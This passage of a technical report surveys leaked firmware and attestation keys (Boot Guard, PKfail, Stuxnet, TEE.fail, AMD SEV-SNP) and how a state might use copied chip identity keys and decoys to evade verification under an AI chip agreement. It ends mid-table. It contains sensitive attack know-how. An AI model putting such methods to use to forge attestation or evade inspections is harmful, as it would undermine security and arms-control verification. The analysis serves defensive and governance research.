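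Measured boot can also miss changes made in memory after the measurement. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which Google's researchers exploited a flaw in the code that starts a computer over a network, then switched off the signature checks in the running firmware. The machine started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which should have blocked it, was still on. The attack changed the firmware only in memory, so a digest taken earlier would still have matched.

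Often nobody compares the digests. Many versions of UEFI, the standard type of PC firmware, lack remote measurement or auditing that could check their lists of trusted keys, according to the CERT Coordination Center's security warning *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024).

### How Boot Guard checks firmware

A PC's firmware is stored in a flash memory chip that somebody could rewrite, so Intel Boot Guard checks the first part of the firmware before it runs. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025), by Matrosov and Pagani of the firmware security company Binarly, describes the steps of this check, which are roughly as follows.

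1. The processor loads a small program signed by Intel.
2. This program reads the key manifest, a file signed by the computer's manufacturer. It compares a digest of the manufacturer's public key with the one in the fuses, then checks the signature.
3. The key manifest identifies a second public key, which the program uses to check another file, the boot policy manifest.
4. The boot policy manifest contains a digest of the initial boot block, the first piece of the manufacturer's firmware. If the digest matches, the boot block starts and loads the rest.

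The fuses prevent an attacker from replacing the manufacturer's key with their own, even if the attacker can rewrite the whole flash chip. But an attacker who has the manufacturer's private key can use it to sign modified firmware that the processor will accept.

Boot Guard can also measure the boot block. If the manufacturer has turned this on, Intel's program records the boot block's digest in the TPM. The manufacturer's leaked keys don't let anyone alter Intel's program, so a verifier could detect a malicious boot block. If measurement is off, the boot block usually has to measure itself, and a malicious one can record a false digest.

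### The LCFC, MSI and Clevo leaks

Three companies have lost control of Boot Guard keys since 2022: LCFC, which makes laptops for Lenovo; MSI, which sells its own computers; and Clevo, which makes laptops that other companies sell under their own brands. The numbers below are from Matrosov and Pagani.

| Company | How the keys got out | Boot Guard private keys | Known to affect |
|---|---|---|---|
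| LCFC | Someone posted 6 GB of firmware code on GitHub in October 2022 | 5 | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, including any affected by another leaked key |
| MSI | A ransomware group published 1.5 TB of stolen data after an attack in April 2023 | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
| Clevo | Clevo included the keys in a firmware update package, discovered in early 2025 | 2 | 15 versions of firmware, mostly for Gigabyte laptops |

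It is still unclear whether the LCFC leak was a mistake or an attack, but Clevo leaked its keys by mistake. Clevo's package contained the two private keys inside a program, and some files stored them without encryption. A user of a firmware forum noticed the keys, and Thierry Laurion passed the discovery to Binarly.

The MSI data also included 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products. Another key in the data can unlock Intel's debugging features, so Matrosov and Pagani consider it more powerful than a Boot Guard key. They found it on 14 devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies, which means the break-in at MSI also exposed other companies' computers.

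To use a leaked Boot Guard key, an attacker has to write to the machine's flash chip, either with physical access or through a privileged software update, according to CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). This makes it harder to attack somebody else's laptop, but is much less of an obstacle to an owner who wants their own machine to give false reports.

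### Why manufacturers keep using leaked keys

In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani searched Binarly's collection of firmware for leaked Boot Guard keys. The share of firmware that relied on them was highest among releases from around 2023. But some firmware released in 2025 still used them, even excluding the Clevo keys.

Manufacturers keep using leaked keys because the digest in the fuses can't be changed. An existing machine accepts only firmware that traces back to that digest, so the manufacturer must keep signing its security updates with the leaked key. A 2025 release with a leaked key may therefore be an update for a 2022 laptop rather than a sign that the manufacturer chose the key for a new product. The data also counts firmware releases, so it doesn't show how many exposed machines are in use.

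If only the second key leaks, manufacturers may be able to recover by signing a new key manifest that names a replacement, if they can also make machines refuse the old manifest. This wouldn't work for Clevo because both keys leaked, as Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) confirms. By October 2025 Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package but had announced no public fix. Owners can watch for unexpected firmware changes, but they would have to replace at least the hardware that contains the fuses to get a machine that rejects the leaked key.

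### What the Platform Key controls

Secure Boot takes over after Boot Guard and decides which bootloaders and other outside programs the firmware may start. It uses four sets of keys and signatures, as Binarly explains:

- **Platform Key:** authorises changes to the Key Exchange Keys.
- **Key Exchange Keys:** authorise changes to the two lists below.
- **Allowed list:** signatures and certificates that the machine accepts.
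- **Forbidden list:** software that the machine must refuse.

The Platform Key doesn't normally sign software, but anyone with its private half and administrator access to the machine can add their own key to the allowed list. The machine will then start any software they sign.

Each manufacturer should generate its own Platform Key and protect it in an HSM. But most buy the base code for their firmware from specialist suppliers, including American Megatrends International (AMI), which provided a test key for development. The key's certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". UEFI does not automatically check for such a warning, so a machine worked normally even if its manufacturer forgot to replace the key.

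### Twelve years of test keys

Binarly announced the problem in July 2024 and named it PKfail. *PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) describes a scan of 80,000 firmware images covering more than ten years. About 10 per cent used test keys or other keys not meant for finished products. Among images from the most recent four years, the figure was 8 per cent. The scan found 22 different keys of this kind.

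Binarly dated the first affected release to May 2012 and the latest to June 2024, and counted almost 900 affected devices, as quoted in TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue*. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives the count as 813 products. The problem lasted twelve years, even though a public vulnerability entry had described it in 2016.

One private key became public in a GitHub repository that appeared in January 2023 with firmware code from AAEON, a device maker. Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) quotes a report that the key file was encrypted with an easily broken four-character password and that the key was in more than 200 models from five manufacturers. The report dates the leak to December 2022, perhaps because the files were added to the project before it was published. AMI had the last copies removed from GitHub in June 2023,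 but the Internet Archive had already saved the repository.

The other test keys aren't known to have leaked, but AMI probably sent them to its customers along with its code, so employees of many companies may have had the private halves. Binarly recommends treating all the test keys as compromised.

Binarly also set up a website where anyone could test firmware. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found untrusted keys in 1,380 of the 13,125 uploaded images, or 10.5 per cent. People chose what to upload, so the sample isn't random, but the rate is close to the one in Binarly's own scan. The affected devices included cash machines and voting machines, and some of the keys came from AMI's competitors. One competitor, Phoenix, told CERT/CC that every independent firmware supplier has had a customer who failed to replace a test key.

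### Replacing a Platform Key

The Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory, so a manufacturer can replace it with a firmware update. Microsoft and its partners also released a tool that replaces it. But an attacker may already have added a key to the allowed list, and replacing the Platform Key wouldn't remove that key. Binarly therefore advises checking and replacing the other three sets as well.

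Measured boot helps more with PKfail than with Boot Guard. An attacker who uses a leaked Platform Key doesn't have to alter the firmware, and genuine firmware records the Secure Boot keys and lists in the TPM before it starts the bootloader. A verifier who examined this record would see the key the attacker added. They could also see the test key, and so identify a vulnerable machine before anyone attacked it.

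The fix still has to be installed on each machine. Supermicro told CERT/CC that its latest firmware had fixed the problem, while Intel said it no longer supported the affected products. The problem seems much rarer in new products, since Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware among 2025 releases.

Using more keys would limit the damage from the next leak. Binarly has found 178 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and only 7 in Acer's. Acer has fewer keys to protect but would probably have to update a larger share of its machines if one leaked.

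### Test keys outside PKfail

A test key is a more serious problem if the hardware stores it permanently. Binarly found a test key, again labelled "DO NOT TRUST", on some Supermicro servers. It signs startup code for the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control the server remotely. Binarly thinks the controller's one-time-writable memory may contain the public half of the key, in which case Supermicro could not replace it in existing servers.

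Supermicro rejected the report. It said that the test key had not leaked, that the company protects it as carefully as its production keys, and that additional code checks the whole firmware image using production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the test key hasn't leaked and that the additional check may exist, but doubt that Supermicro protects the test key as carefully as its production keys. The test key was still in use in 2025.

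AMD made a related mistake with microcode, the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. AMD's processors checked the signature on an update with a function that was safe only if its key stayed secret. Google's researchers found that, from the first Zen processors to at least the fourth generation, AMD had used an example key printed in a US government standard. This let the researchers forge valid updates without stealing a key, including one that made the instruction that supplies random numbers return 4 every time.

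### Stuxnet's signed drivers

The best-known case of a state using manufacturers' signing keys is Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The United States and Israel probably created it together, according to an article Packet Storm reposted as *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0*. The keys belonged to two Taiwanese chip companies, Realtek and JMicron. They signed Windows drivers, the software that lets Windows control hardware, rather than firmware, and Windows accepted the worm's drivers as the companies' own.

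Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* dates the first Stuxnet driver signed with Realtek's key to 25 January 2010. Verisign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it on 16 July. The next day, the security company ESET found a Stuxnet driver signed with JMicron's key, and Verisign revoked that certificate on 22 July.

Revoking the certificates stopped the attackers from signing more drivers, but Windows kept loading the existing ones without a warning, according to *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky. The companies' genuine drivers kept working for the same reason. In a mailing-list post signed "Peter", a cryptographer argued that blocking the genuine drivers could do more damage than the worm, and called such a certificate "too widely-used to revoke".

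An attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key if machines still accept an old, flawed startup program that Microsoft signed. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used a Windows program of this kind to attack diplomatic organisations in Central Asia. Its certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but machines will still run the program unless someone adds the certificate to their forbidden list. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 more such programs, which Microsoft revoked only in June 2026.

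### How the attackers got the keys

*A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet* (Goretsky, 2010) reports that JMicron had used the same certificate to sign its own drivers. This rules out someone having tricked Verisign into issuing a false certificate in JMicron's name. Goretsky concluded that the attackers had stolen the certificate, but nobody has publicly established how.

Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which led to several theories. Symantec suggested that someone may have physically entered both buildings, but labelled this speculation. Kaspersky thought an insider or certificate-stealing malware might have been responsible. F-Secure had speculated about a break-in to Realtek's source-code systems. The shared location is weak evidence for any of these theories, since many of Taiwan's chip companies are in that park.

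Later attacks make a computer break-in a somewhat more likely explanation. Duqu, a spying program closely related to Stuxnet, had a driver signed with the key of C-Media, another Taiwanese chip company. The Intercept dates that signature to August 2009, more than two years before the certificate was revoked in October 2011. In 2015 the Duqu attackers used a certificate belonging to the electronics manufacturer Foxconn.

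Kaspersky had no confirmation that any of the companies whose certificates were misused had been hacked. However, Securelist's *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module* reports that the same attackers had infected other hardware manufacturers in the Asia-Pacific region in 2014 and 2015. Kaspersky found no unrelated malware signed with these certificates, which suggests that the attackers stole the keys themselves rather than buying them on a market open to others. The attackers didn't appear to reuse certificates across Duqu campaigns, so Kaspersky suspected that they had others in reserve.

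## Attestation keys extracted from Intel and AMD processors

Stuxnet's creators needed signing keys that belonged to two chip companies, but a server's owner already has a useful key inside the machine, if they can extract it. In the cases below, researchers extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors in their own laboratories and could then sign false reports. The keys were not weak or shared, and no one is known to have stolen anything from either company to get them.

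These keys support confidential computing on a server's main processor. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, and its newer TDX protects whole virtual machines (simulated computers that can share one server). AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP. All three encrypt the protected data in memory and use attestation to show the customer that the protection is on.

### Intel's chain of keys

An Intel processor derives its identity key, called the provisioning certification key (PCK), from a root provisioning key set at manufacture. Intel no longer publishes documentation on the root provisioning key, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*.

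The processors in a multi-processor server also share platform root keys, which the owner registers with Intel when setting up the machine. Part of the server's identity is therefore created at the owner's site rather than in Intel's factory.

The chain from Intel to a report has four steps:

1. Intel's root key signs a certificate for an issuing key.
2. The issuing key signs a certificate for the PCK.
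3. A small protected program from Intel uses the PCK to sign an attestation key, which a second Intel program has created.
4. The second program uses the attestation key to sign reports on the software that the customer wants to check.

Besides the usual checks, the verifier finds out whether the machine has Intel's latest security updates. According to an Intel set-up guide, a valid chain guarantees that a genuine Intel processor produced the report. This holds only while the PCK stays secret. As with a TPM's EK, a thief with a copy can make verifiers accept attestation keys from any computer.

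In 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies had already extracted the root provisioning key of some older Intel Celeron processors. According to SC Media, Intel replied that the researchers had physical access to the machines and that the machines were not up to date. A year later, Intel's point about outdated machines no longer applied.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had recovered a PCK from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail*, the paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues on the attack, describes a device built for less than $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand.

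With the PCK, they certified their own attestation keys and could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, even with neither protection running. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), an overview by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the attack takes about 15 minutes. One forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it gave nonsense values for the machine's software.

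The underlying weakness is that the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. For example, if a 3 stored at some location always becomes 51, an observer who learns this can recognise the 3 whenever 51 appears there. If the values a program stores depend on a secret key, these repetitions can reveal the key. Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could encrypt only 512 MB of memory. Intel changed the method for servers so that SGX could encrypt up to 1 TB.

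Four weeks before TEE.fail, a team with some of the same members announced a similar attack, WireTap, which recovered an SGX attestation key from a server with older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* also puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. The team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and received a secret that only genuine machines were supposed to get.

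Buying newer hardware did not avoid the problem. WireTap worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, and Intel's announcement about the later attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6.

Protecting the PCK better would not have been enough either, because Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret's master key by attacking Secret's own program, without using a PCK. All of Secret's machines share this master key, much as Keystone's wallets shared one key for the authenticity test. Chuang and colleagues also attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have read BuilderNet's secrets and traded ahead of its users undetected.

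### A borrowed GPU report

The attack also defeated NVIDIA's GPU checks, although nobody recovered a GPU's key. A customer who rents a protected virtual machine with a GPU attached receives two reports, one signed by the processor and one by the GPU. The GPU's report has a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root key, but it did not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The customer relied on the software in the virtual machine to get the report from the right GPU, and on the processor's report to show that this software was genuine.

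An attacker with a stolen Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) can forge the processor's report and run any software. That software can relay the customer's nonce to a GPU in another computer and return the GPU's signed report. The GPU's signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh, so its report passes verification along with the forged one.

Chuang and colleagues tried this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running programs inside TDX. One was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection, so the operator could have read everything the users typed.

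A register of which GPU belongs in which server would expose a borrowed GPU, but not a registered GPU that the owner had moved to another building. To rule out such a move, the processor and the GPU would have to confirm to each other that they are connected, and the verifier would need to trust the processor's identity key as well as the GPU's.

### AMD's versioned keys

AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor that holds the identity key and signs reports. In the first versions, this key, called the chip endorsement key, never changed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how Robert Buhren and two colleagues recovered it in 2019. A server's owner could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, use it to extract the key, and then sign reports listing any firmware version. AMD's updates did not prevent this, because an updated machine still had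 the same key.

AMD therefore gave SEV-SNP a key that depends on the firmware version. The chip starts with a root seed stored in its fuses and repeatedly applies a one-way function, producing a different result for each firmware version. In a toy example with four firmware versions, the function squares a number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Firmware version | Secret it receives |
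|---|---|
| 3 | 7 (the root seed) |
| 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 76 |
| 0 | 54 |

Version 1 can calculate version 0's secret by applying the function to 76, but it cannot work back to 50 with the much stronger function that AMD uses. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore gets only keys that verifiers already distrust. Real version numbers go up to 255, and the chip repeats the process for three layers of software.

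All of this depends on the root seed, which researchers had already extracted in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported that they had recovered the seed using only software from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor, and found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from writing to them. Write access was enough to recover the seed, which let them sign reports for any firmware version.

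AMD told the researchers that it saw no need for action, because the attack relies on the older flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls that first step a legacy attack that firmware has prevented since 2021. The newer firmware does prevent it on machines running that firmware, but Milan's startup code is permanent and cannot reject old versions. An owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and present the machine as fully updated, which the versioned keys were supposed to prevent. The attack also doesn't require anyone to open the server, so AMD can't dismiss it as a physical attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, and later generations may protect their fuses better.

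A verifier gets the certificate for a chip's current key from AMD's online service by supplying the chip's identifier and firmware versions, so AMD must be able to determine the matching public key without contacting the chip. Three firmware layers with 256 possible versions each give almost 17 million combinations per chip, each with its own key. It therefore seems more likely that AMD keeps each chip's seed, or something derived from it, than that it calculated every public key in the factory. The Ritual employee's overview also argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, but acknowledges that this is speculative. If so, keys could leak from the manufacturers as well as from the processors.

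TEE.fail did less damage to AMD's identity keys. On AMD's newer Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. The leak is serious for the program's owner, but the key doesn't let anyone impersonate the processor. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, which can forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware.

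### Attackers outside the threat model

A threat model states which attackers a product is supposed to resist. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by pointing out that their threat models exclude anyone with physical access to the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD does not plan a fix. Intel indicated to the researchers that an update can't repair the memory encryption of existing processors, so these servers will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

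The exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. A stranger would have to get past the guards and biometric locks of a large data centre and attach equipment to a running server. The cloud company would lose much of its business if customers found out it had attacked them. An insider with 15 minutes alone with the machine is a more realistic danger.

Excluding physical attacks makes much less sense when the verifier wants to check on the person who holds the machine. Blockchains such as Secret used attestation so that anyone could join with their own server without others having to trust them. The server's owner is then the most likely attacker and has physical access. An agreement on AI chips would have the same problem, since each state would hold the chips that others wanted to check.

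According to the Ritual employee's overview, every network that published a response to TEE.fail either added its own controls on who could join or already had some, rather than relying on a valid attestation report alone.

AMD's advisory *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes an attack that needs physical access and could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model but released firmware fixes anyway, between November 2025 and April 2026. So the companies will sometimes defend against a machine's owner when an update is enough, but fixing TEE.fail would require new hardware.

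### Revoking a key and resetting a machine

The TEE.fail team also put a program online that signed fake reports on request with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject these reports, which it could do only because the researchers were using the key in public. Intel asked everyone who runs a verifier to download the new lists, and noted that the checking tool supplied with the program would still accept the fakes because it used a stored copy of the old list.

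A stolen PCK also causes trouble for people who buy the machine later. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod pointed out that someone could extract the key from a processor months or years before selling it, then use the key once the new owner had put the machine to work. Elod asked how an owner could restore trust in such a processor, how long it would take, and whether physically inspecting the machine and then locking it up would be enough. The question had no reply by November 2025.

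Intel's documents contain a partial answer to a stolen key, the SGX factory reset, which gives a server a new platform identity. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft internet standard by three Intel employees, recommends that the operator perform this reset as a routine step when a machine changes hands. The draft does not present it as a cure for a stolen key.

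A reset helps only if verifiers stop accepting the old identity and the machine is somewhere the attacker can't reach. Verifiers may stop accepting the old identity because Intel revokes its certificate or because they check that the identity belongs to a known owner. Otherwise, the attacker can keep using the old key. The machine has to be out of reach because a reset doesn't fix the weakness in the memory encryption, so the same attack would work on the new key.

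The outlook is worse for an AMD Milan processor whose root seed has leaked, because the seed is in fuses and every version of the key is derived from it. As with NVIDIA's GPUs, a verifier's only option would be to stop trusting that chip.

### Naming the owner

If a report can't show that a processor is in safe hands, someone else has to vouch for it. Chuang and colleagues mention two approaches that several blockchain projects have begun to adopt. In one, the verifier asks for evidence that the machine is in a known cloud company's data centre. In the other, stricter approach, the verifier accepts only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. This list works like a public-key register, except that someone draws it up after the chips have been installed. It would not reveal that a key had leaked before its processor was added.

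Intel's version of the first approach is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 workshop paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, describes how it works.

1. When the cloud company installs a server, the machine generates its platform identity.
2. The company signs a statement that this identity is part of its inventory.
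3. The server includes the identity in every attestation report.
4. The verifier checks the report and the company's statement, and confirms that both contain the same identity.

Someone who extracts a PCK from a server at home could still sign reports, but the reports would not match any cloud company's statement. The attacker would need a key from a server that a trusted company has endorsed. This is a considerable improvement, because getting that key requires entering a guarded building, bribing someone who works there, or obtaining a server before it is installed or after it is removed. But a key from an endorsed server would let the attacker sign reports under the company's name from anywhere.

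Some cloud attestation reports currently don't prove that a machine is in the provider's data centre. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so according to the overview, anyone could run it on a server in a basement and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft and Amazon already sign statements that a machine is in their clouds, each in its own format. Google was reportedly working on something similar in the first half of 2026, while smaller hosting companies had no equivalent.

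In the forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a program that reads a machine's identity. By July 2026, according to Bronk and colleagues, Intel was offering open-source programs for creating and checking endorsements. The overview's author found no equivalent for AMD's processors.

Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that Intel does not sign the statements, so each verifier has to decide which companies to believe. The company that signs may not be the owner. They also note that a company cannot revoke an individual endorsement. If it finds a problem with one, it can either wait for the endorsement to expire or revoke the signing key's certificate, which cancels every endorsement signed with that key. The draft advises companies to keep the validity period short, but Intel's program sets it to five years by default.

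### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use the name "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic evidence that a machine is in a known provider's facility. They compare POE with the design in the 2025 paper *Proof of Cloud*, which they also worked on. That design adds a TPM that belongs to the data centre. The processor and the TPM measure some of the same software, and the verifier checks that their measurements agree and limits how long they may take to answer. Unlike POE, the design also checks the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines on a server. It requires the data centre to set up and maintain much more.

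An alliance of blockchain projects, also called Proof of Cloud, relies on human witnesses instead. At the first level, they confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor. The second level would add the TPM checks, and the third would monitor machines continuously. Only the first was operating when the overview appeared, and its public register could not yet be searched. Sending witnesses to every processor is slow, but unlike POE, it allows someone other than the provider to sign.

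Each of these methods now in use records only where a machine was when someone checked. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data centre operator could later move an endorsed server out of the building. The server would keep its identity, and its reports would continue to pass until the provider corrected its inventory or the endorsement expired. With Intel's default setting, someone could have almost five years to work on the machine in private.

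## What a state could do with chip identity keys under an agreement on AI chips

A state that had signed an agreement on AI chips might secretly move thousands of them out of its declared data centres to train a model that the agreement prohibits. If it had copies of the chips' identity keys, it could leave decoys in their place that would pass every remote check. Inspectors would discover the swap only by physically examining the hardware.

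No such agreement exists yet, and the nearest case is from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The paper suggests screening chips by serial number, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. The replicas would have failed that test, though one able to answer with a copied key would pass.

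### What a state can do that a criminal cannot

A government may be able to order a manufacturer to use its keys, whereas a criminal has to steal them. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no appeal court ruled on the order. Other orders might never become public. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires organisations to help the intelligence services and to keep that help secret. Chip makers are convenient targets for such orders because, as the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default in systems that use confidential computing.

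A state can also get its own people hired at a factory, and it may need fewer of them to copy keys than to change a chip's design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites someone with experience in chip manufacturing who said that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and the finished chips are tested for anomalies. Copying a file of keys might take only one administrator and would leave the chips unchanged.

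A state could copy chip keys years before it signed an agreement, when nobody was looking for such a theft. Criminals usually have to use a stolen key to make money from it, which gives the victim a chance to notice, but a state can keep the key unused until it needs it. States have been this patient before. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades it sold other governments machines whose ciphers its owners could break, though the full story only came out in 2020.

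Finally, a state can take chips it owns to a laboratory and destroy as many as it likes while trying to extract their keys. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the electron microscopes and ion beams used for this are getting cheaper, although smaller features and extra layers make it harder to find the right part of a modern chip. But a destroyed chip can't train a model, so the state would gain nothing by putting a decoy in its place unless it could extract the key and leave the chip working.

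Taking apart a few hundred chips might reveal a way to extract identity keys. TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's server processors, takes about 15 minutes and leaves the processor usable, so one set of equipment could attack 1,000 processors in about 250 hours. That equipment would not fit an H100, because the H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, and nobody has publicly extracted an identity key from one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

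### China's questions about the H20

Distrust of chip makers has already affected sales. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a GPU the company designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator, which published no technical evidence, said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions and claimed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

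NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that GPUs should never have kill switches or back doors, because hackers could use them too.

Despite the denial, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA reportedly asked suppliers to stop work on it that August. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China. The government also wants to help Chinese chip makers, so security may not have been the only reason.

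Since then, NVIDIA has introduced software called Fleet Intelligence and required newer cloud companies outside the United States to use it, and Congress has moved closer to a law on chip location. Customers install Fleet Intelligence knowingly, so it is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20. But it will probably make Chinese officials more suspicious, because they have little reason to distinguish an American tool for verifying a chip's location from one for spying on it.

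China can't confirm NVIDIA's denial that its chips have back doors by testing a few GPUs from the outside, since NVIDIA could sign different firmware later. American inspectors would have the same difficulty with chips from Huawei, which has its own plans for confidential computing. Concern about subtle back doors is one reason *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that rival blocs design security components together.

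### How much protection is enough

Researchers disagree about which attacker to prepare for. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits that stop a chip from working without regular authorisation. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It might one day also withstand a state openly attacking its own chips, which is harder to stop. Scher and Thiergart start with the most capable states, which possess the chips and may spend billions of dollars on evasion.

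Baker and colleagues consider a scenario in which the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user may all be working together on a government's orders. Hardware security usually relies on trusting at least one of them, and several experts interviewed for the paper said the scenario differed from the ones they normally consider.

Proposals also differ on how hard cheating has to be. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. They think existing AI chips are probably too insecure for this and that better ones would take at least two years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure that would have to withstand even attacks by states, though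 early versions might not.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that a state's laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but that probing thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear safeguards. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states, since it would affect a whole production run.

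Much of the disagreement is about how often inspectors will visit. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often substitute for secure technology. Without visits, the chip has to protect its own key, which is difficult. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever security researchers had obtained a hardware security module, they had broken it. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

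Ansari's standard is reasonable for a chip that inspectors will see again, but it is much less useful against decoys, because the marks of tampering would be on the chip the state had taken away while inspectors examined the decoy. Copying keys at the factory leaves no marks on the chip. The argument about expense applies to slow work with a microscope, but not to a quick method like TEE.fail.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a stronger protection, in which the chip derives its key from physical measurements of its enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements and destroys the key. This could stop an owner from extracting the key, but it would not help if someone at the factory had recorded the measurements.

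### How a register of public keys would work

A state can cheat without decoys by declaring only some of its chips if nobody knows how many it has. A public-key register makes this much harder because it lists every genuine chip. Each state declares which of the listed chips it has and where they are. If no state declares a chip and there is no record of its destruction, the chip is missing and somebody has to account for it.

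During an inspection, every declared chip signs a fresh nonce. The inspectors look up each chip's public key in a register, mark that entry as present, and investigate any key that is not in the register or that another device has already used. The parties can each keep a full copy of the register and compare digests, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. Factories would add new chips to the register in batches and close each batch before shipping it.

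Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, which makes it practical to register new chips. But millions of chips already exist, and nobody has tracked them centrally. The register would have to rely on manufacturers' records and owners' declarations for those chips, and a state might already have hidden some.

Even a perfect register contains only public keys. It can't show who has copies of the private ones.

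### Five losses and four checks

The table assumes that inspectors use all four checks and that the state never connects the chips it has moved to a network the inspectors can reach.

| What the state has | Certificate chain | Public-key register | Search for duplicate identities | Physical examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | Decoy passes, because the certificate is genuine | Decoy passes, because the key is on the list | Finds nothing while the original stays silent | Exposes the decoy if inspectors pick it |
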